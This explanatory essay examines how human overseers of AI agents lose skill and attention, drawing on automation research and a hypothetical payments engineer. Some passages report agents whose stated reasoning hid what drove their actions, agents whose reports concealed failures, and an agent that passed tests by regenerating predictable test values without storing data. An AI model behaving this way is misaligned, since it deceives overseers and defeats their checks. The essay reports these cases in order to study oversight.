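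The main reason for stopping is that the final check might miss a failure. For example, the engineer might approve a fix and tests that are both based on the agent's misdiagnosis. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the final check catches every failure, so a wrong result only requires another attempt. It also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues argue that chains could still be worthwhile if each added step made the check slightly longer. But in the example with steps A, B and C, the full chain would take longer than the 35.4-minute division if each check took more than about nine minutes instead of four.

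They looked for chains in two sets of data. One contained the tasks of more than 850 American occupations, which a language model had put in order. The other contained 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, in the order recorded by people who do the work. In both, tasks that people did with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. The runs were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes.

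In the occupations, a task was about four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did, once the researchers allowed for the type of occupation or activity. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. People used AI for a smaller share of the business processes when the tasks that suited AI were more scattered, but the researchers could not detect this effect in the occupations.

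These patterns fit the model but don't confirm its explanation. The data on AI use came from conversations with Claude, so two neighbouring tasks in an occupation may have come from different people on different days, and nothing in the data shows that anyone ran them as one chain. We can also infer little from these data about today's agents, which can work for hours between checks and probably complete much longer runs.

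### Work in short pieces

Until agents can work for hours on every task, many handovers will come after short waits. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Eleven switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven used their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan because they could not predict whether the agent would finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this often felt like a waste of time.

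In a separate experiment, 16 people used agents to build small web tools or make short videos. With an ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. They still had to keep the task in mind while they were away, because the agent might finish or need an answer at any moment. One participant said, "your vigilance is everywhere".

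Pu and colleagues also tested a side chat where participants could ask about the agent's decisions and develop ideas for the same task while they waited. The share of time they spent in other tabs fell to 13%. Their attention felt less fragmented, with the median rating falling from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but the work felt more mentally demanding, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5. The experiment was small and each task lasted about 15 minutes, so it does not show whether people would want to work this way all day.

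Logs of developers' work suggest a smaller change. *Evolving with AI* (2026) estimates that context switches increased by about 6.4 a month among developers who used AI tools and decreased by about 7.6 a month among those who did not. In the accompanying survey, 53% of developers reported no difference, 26% said they switched more often and 21% said less. One developer switched less because they no longer had to stop and search Google. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in their work could explain the changes in the logs.

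These results are compatible. An assistant that answers a question inside the program where a developer is already working removes an interruption, while an agent that works alone for a minute or two creates a gap that the developer may fill with another task. The payments engineer could experience both in the same afternoon, searching documentation less often but keeping track of more half-finished repairs.

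Agents also have trouble returning to unfinished work, so a company may not be able to rely on them to handle the switching between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on tasks interleaved with other unfinished tasks in the same body of code. Switching lowered the agents' success rate on the task being tested by an average of 11.5 percentage points, with losses ranging from 6 to 15 points. Adding software that selected the relevant history and kept a short summary of each task raised one agent system's completion rate by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. An engineer who returns to a repair after working on three others may therefore be relying on an agent that has also lost track of it.

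## What can keep people able to do their part?

A summary can help an agent return to unfinished work, but an engineer who takes over from the agent also needs recent practice, and automation removes much of it. Bainbridge suggested several remedies in 1983, and many current proposals for AI agents resemble hers.

### Reserving routine work for people

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that idea was "laughable", the plant's owners would have to provide simulator practice instead. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, also treats restoring the lost practice as the most straightforward remedy for deskilling, at least in principle.

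Aviation regulators have given similar advice for years. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that professional pilots turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload was low, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2013). In 2017 it added that airlines should encourage manual flying and let crews judge when to do it, according to Werfelman (2017). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller guidance. A passage posted on a pilots' forum encourages hand-flying whole departures and arrivals "at least periodically", with different parts of the automation switched off. The European regulator, EASA, has revised its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but the bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

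None of this shows how much practice is enough. The FAA's 2017 alert warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have a scientific basis. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* cites an airline industry survey with 5,650 respondents, which concluded that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. But a survey of opinion can't show how many hours pilots need.

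The 747 pilots in Casner's study had mostly kept their hand-flying skills but were weaker at diagnosing problems. A payments company that copies the airlines should therefore have its engineers practise diagnosing problems, and worry less about whether they can still type code quickly.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best experiment on handing work back to people. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation checked the state of the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only people who had been monitoring the automation poorly did so.

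Every group was bad at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had the chance to take over caught significantly more failures. This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work makes people better monitors for a while. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it does not show that the same spell would preserve a skill for months.

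*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies, including its own, as evidence that moving tasks between person and machine can have benefits such as improving performance and situation awareness and maintaining skills. It also recommends reducing automation during quiet periods, since too little work can be as dangerous as too much. The payments engineer could take over routine faults from the agent on slow afternoons, when a longer repair does the least harm.

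Some employers already set aside time without AI. The consultancy BCG describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design assignments and team reviews. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI. The website *No AI Fridays* proposes that software teams turn off their AI assistants one day a week, but it names only one adopter, HTMX, whose self-described chief executive runs the site. Yana Lubnina (2026) reports in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* ("They fear for the development of young employees") that Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles.

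None of these accounts measures whether employees can still do the work that AI took over. Puzzles seem the least promising, because they don't involve that work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) makes a more relevant proposal, that people alternate between assisted and unassisted work and take on harder problems over time, but does not test it.

The time lost to reserved practice is easier to estimate than its benefit. In the earlier illustration, an engineer needs 240 minutes to fix a fault by hand and 60 minutes with the agent. The following figures are for a year of 250 working days.

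| Work the engineer does by hand | Faults fixed in a year | Output lost | Causes found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0% | 0 |
| One day a month | 1,928 | 3.6% | 24 |
| One fault a week | 1,850 | 7.5% | 50 |
| One day a week | 1,700 | 15% | 100 |

Before the agent arrived, the engineer fixed 500 faults a year. Even working by hand one full day a week, the engineer would fix more than three times that number. Fixing one fault a week by hand seems better than working by hand one day a month, because it provides practice every week, though it takes about twice as much time. Nobody knows whether finding the causes of 50 faults a year is enough to keep an experienced engineer competent.

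### Rehearsing rare failures

People need simulation to prepare for rare events. Fixing routine faults by hand will not prepare an engineer for a night when the billing database contains thousands of wrong charges. Bainbridge thought that even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that accurate fast reactions required a realistic one. Simple pictures of a control panel could train people to spot only faults that show up in steady readings, so trainees need a changing simulation to learn to spot faults that appear as changes over time.

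A software company already has much of what it needs for this practice, because engineers can break a test copy of the service without hurting anyone. One engineer could corrupt some records and slow down a connection, then ask a colleague to restore the service without telling them what is wrong. This mainly takes the engineers' time, plus the work of making the copy behave like the live service under load.

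Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, and even when designers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. A trainer can present unfamiliar events so that trainees practise solving problems with the information available. Written procedures cannot replace this training, because they do not cover every possibility and the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

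At the payments company, a general strategy might be to stop new charges before looking for the cause of a fault, compare the service's records with the bank's, and change one thing at a time. These habits would help with many faults the trainer never thought of.

There is little evidence that such training works. In Casner's study, pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed, although with 16 pilots the study could easily have missed a benefit. Training may also fail if it is too predictable, because people can learn to recognise the usual exercise without learning to diagnose anything.

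BCG reports that some organisations run "AI failure drills", in which employees have to deal with invented facts and other strange answers from an AI system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, also covers planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's real output to see whether the person overseeing it notices. A company could respond to a missed canary by giving that person a break, different work or retraining.

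Canaries, or deliberately planted errors, would give engineers feedback on their approvals, which they otherwise almost never get when the agent is reliable. But Bainbridge considered something similar and thought that artificially increasing the computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's releases is bad and the company plants an error in one in 100. An engineer who handles 2,000 releases a year would see about 20 planted errors and two real ones, and might start treating every error as a test. The company would also need a reliable way to remove each canary before release.

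Drills on the test copy avoid both dangers, but engineers know they are in a drill and pay more attention than usual. Regular drills and a few canaries that engineers know to expect might be a reasonable compromise.

### Making the agent's work possible to follow

A company can also change the agent so that people need less skill to catch its mistakes. Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must work at a speed the operator can keep up with and use methods and criteria the operator can follow, even when another method would be technically better. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace it back to the point where the disagreement began.

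Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Some versions of the Fitts list count people's gradual decline in performance under strain as a human strength. She thought designers should not copy this in machines, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. If a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, the system should report unusual movements as well as failures. An agent that keeps restarting a stalled payments process could report how often it has done so, and stop after the third restart in an hour.

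AI agents make this harder because many of them describe their reasoning in ordinary language, which can be easy to follow but inaccurate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. They argue against relying on better explanations to solve the oversight problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions.

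Passing tests can be misleading too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes an agent asked to speed up a data storage system. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test values were predictable, so it regenerated them when they were requested. An engineer who could follow the method would probably have rejected it immediately, but one who saw only the test results would have had no reason to.

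A method that people can follow may be slower or less effective than a solution that an agent finds and no engineer would have tried. The company might accept a strange solution that works when the change is to an internal report, but it could reasonably insist on a method people can follow when the change affects how it charges cards.

### Giving people whole functions

Practice schemes add work to a job that may still consist of fragments. Designers can instead give the person a whole function, so that ordinary work maintains the knowledge needed for the difficult steps. Measures of coherence can help designers find ways to divide the work like this, though nobody has shown that these measures predict how well people perform.

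BCG reports that Shell has reorganised some work in this way. People are responsible for interpretation, validation and final decisions, and colleagues review important results. Junior employees have to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports better questions, clearer reasoning and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures. BCG is a consultancy that sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in such success stories.

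A company can also divide work by case instead of by step. Suppose the payments company has eight engineers, and each week one of them works without the agent, handling each of their assigned faults from start to finish. That engineer also recovers the service if it fails. The team would fix 290 faults a week instead of 320, about 9% fewer. Each engineer would work this way about six weeks a year and fix about 60 faults by hand in that time.

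Unlike separate practice sessions, this arrangement gives the engineer who gets the call at night recent knowledge of the system as well as recent practice, because they have spent the week working in it. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues offers some indirect support, since its participants took back a complete task for a short time. No comparable trial has shown that weekly turns would work for engineers who supervise agents, and seven weeks might be too long between turns.

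### Protecting the people who oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a stronger claim than Bainbridge did. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgment and knowledge that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired reviewer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers then use approvals as a measure of success in training the next model, the new agent will produce more such plans, and reviewers will scrutinise them even less.

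Each part of the loop is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show that it has happened. Developers can break the loop by training on evidence other than approvals, such as whether a release later failed.

The paper groups its remedies into six kinds. The examples here apply them to the payments company.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | The engineer writes down a likely cause before seeing the agent's answer |
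| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together instead of asking about each command |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The company checks whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same |
| Training | The engineer regularly finds causes without the agent |
| Workload | Engineers take enforced breaks and share long reviews |
| Role design | The person who approves releases has no target for how many to approve |

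Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi did not test these remedies. They took most of them from earlier research, and cite the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in support of rotating people between tasks. They mark two as their own proposals. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

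Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know the company is timing them could also leave a page open while they do something else. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that add friction to make them rely less on AI.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* proposes similar friction. The system would show a reviewer counterexamples and ask for an independent judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation. Agents would condense logs into readable evidence, and people would review only cases that are disputed, carry serious risk or need someone with authority. These ideas are also untested, and filtering out routine cases would take away some of the practice that the paper recommends preserving.

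The most relevant recent trial involved learners instead of experienced overseers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment on fraction arithmetic with 704 people. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full solutions on request, and everyone then took a test without it. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. Some could earn more points by using less help. A correct answer earned ten points with little or no help, but only one after a request for the full solution.

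The feedback cut the odds of requesting a complete answer by about half. It also raised test performance, with an odds ratio of 1.51, which would take someone from 60% correct to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The feedback result is encouraging because people could still ask for anything. By contrast, Maier and colleagues cite studies in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and people found ways around the restrictions.

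*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used a simulated AI assistant more when asking it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse after the assistant was removed. This does not prove that the help caused the poor performance, because people who were struggling may have asked more often. The paper suggests having people make a first attempt, delaying help and offering partial hints.

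Both experiments used short tasks that people were learning or practising. An engineer with ten years' experience and a queue of faults might read a message about lost practice once and then ignore it. Even so, a weekly note with the number of causes the engineer has found without the agent would be easy to try.

### Automating the rest, or stopping safely

If people are the weak part of the system, the company could instead stop relying on their skill, either by automating the remaining steps too or by having the system stop safely when something goes wrong. Bainbridge accepted this for some processes, depending mainly on how fast they fail and how much it costs to stop them.

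| Situation | Bainbridge's answer |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is happening and respond |
| There is less time, but the failure is not immediate | A highly practised person buys time, and the machine does whatever the person has no time for |
| The process fails within seconds and without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |
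| The same, but no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable | Do not build the process |

The last row matters because designers often treat a human operator as the solution to any problem the machine cannot handle. If no person could respond in time, assigning one only gives the company someone to blame. A company that uses agents can make a milder version of the same choice by refusing the agent a permission. For example, if nobody could reverse a batch of wrong refunds in time, the agent should not be able to send refunds in batches.

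*Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes ways to make stopping less disruptive. A company can run a new version on copies of real traffic, release it to a small group of users, and then extend it gradually, using automatic checks to detect problems. If a check fails, the system restores the old version. When nobody is available to answer a question, the agent should take only reversible actions. The paper also suggests that an agent should ask for help when a case is unlike earlier ones, such as its first four-figure refund after thousands of refunds below $100.

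These measures probably help the payments company more than any amount of training. Recovering from a fault that reaches ten shops for five minutes takes much less skill than recovering from one that reaches every shop for an hour. But the measures also recreate the leftover principle on a smaller scale, because the engineer gets only the recoveries that automatic restoration cannot handle.

Full automation is better when the human part contributes little. In an invented example, an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each of 2,000 releases a year, about 333 hours in total, and two of the releases are bad.

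| Share of bad releases the engineer catches | Bad releases stopped in a year | Hours of review for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 185 |
| 50% | 1 | 333 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1,667 |

At 90%, the review may well be worth the time, because one bad release could charge thousands of customers twice. At 10%, the company would probably do better to end the reviews and spend the hours on better tests and more gradual releases. The company would need canaries or something like them to find out which row applies. If it keeps a weak review for legal reasons or for accountability, it should not count on it for safety.

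*Reality Is the Final Verifier* says it is practical to build whole systems without these outer safeguards where the goal, the operating conditions and the possible harm are all tightly limited. Its clearest example is a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can check every one, and nobody disagrees about what the sum should be. Double billing fits these conditions less well, because only the shop and its customers know whether a second order was genuine.

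Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reject the argument that better-aligned AI (AI that more reliably does what people want) will make human oversight obsolete. They say that the argument depends on future advances, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Improvements in agents could weaken the first objection but not the second.

Full automation also leaves people work to do. Bainbridge quotes a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues, who noted that even highly automated systems need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. If the payments company automated all eleven steps, someone would still have to decide what the agent may do and change the system when card rules change. That person would need to understand a service that nobody repairs by hand any more.

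### Who pays for the practice?

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most training. A company can estimate how much time that training would take. Suppose an engineer makes 2,000 releases a year. If one in 50 fails, the engineer performs 40 recoveries and may need no extra practice. If one in 1,000 fails, the engineer performs only two, and the company might add a four-hour drill each month. That is 48 hours of practice a year, or 24 hours for every real recovery.

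The 48 hours of drills take up only about 2% of a working year. They look wasteful only because failures are so rare that the number of drill hours per failure is high.

The harder problem is that the managers who make time for practice may not be the ones who benefit. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of faults fixed loses output this month when staff practise, while the benefit may be a shorter failure next year, under a different manager. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore want companies to remove targets that discourage careful review. BCG reports that at CNIL, the French data protection authority, managers assess how well employees challenge AI output as well as how well they use it. Points had no effect in Maier's online experiment, so rewards alone may not change what people do, although a promotion matters more than points.

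Few companies seem to be acting to preserve skills yet. BCG asked 70 senior executives about the loss of skills, and half said they already saw it in their organisations. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or specific initiatives to deal with it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. These figures are the impressions of a small sample of executives. The companies' hesitation is partly reasonable, because Margondai and colleagues find that the field evidence for lost skill is still limited and contested.

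An industry can spread the burden of practice by requiring it of everyone. Pilots lose the right to fly on instruments if they go too long without doing it, so no airline can gain an advantage by skipping that practice. The guidance on manual flying is weaker because it leaves the decision to each airline. Software engineers have no equivalent rule, so a payments company that holds monthly drills has to compete with companies that don't.

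Employees may be more willing to practise than their managers are to let them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.
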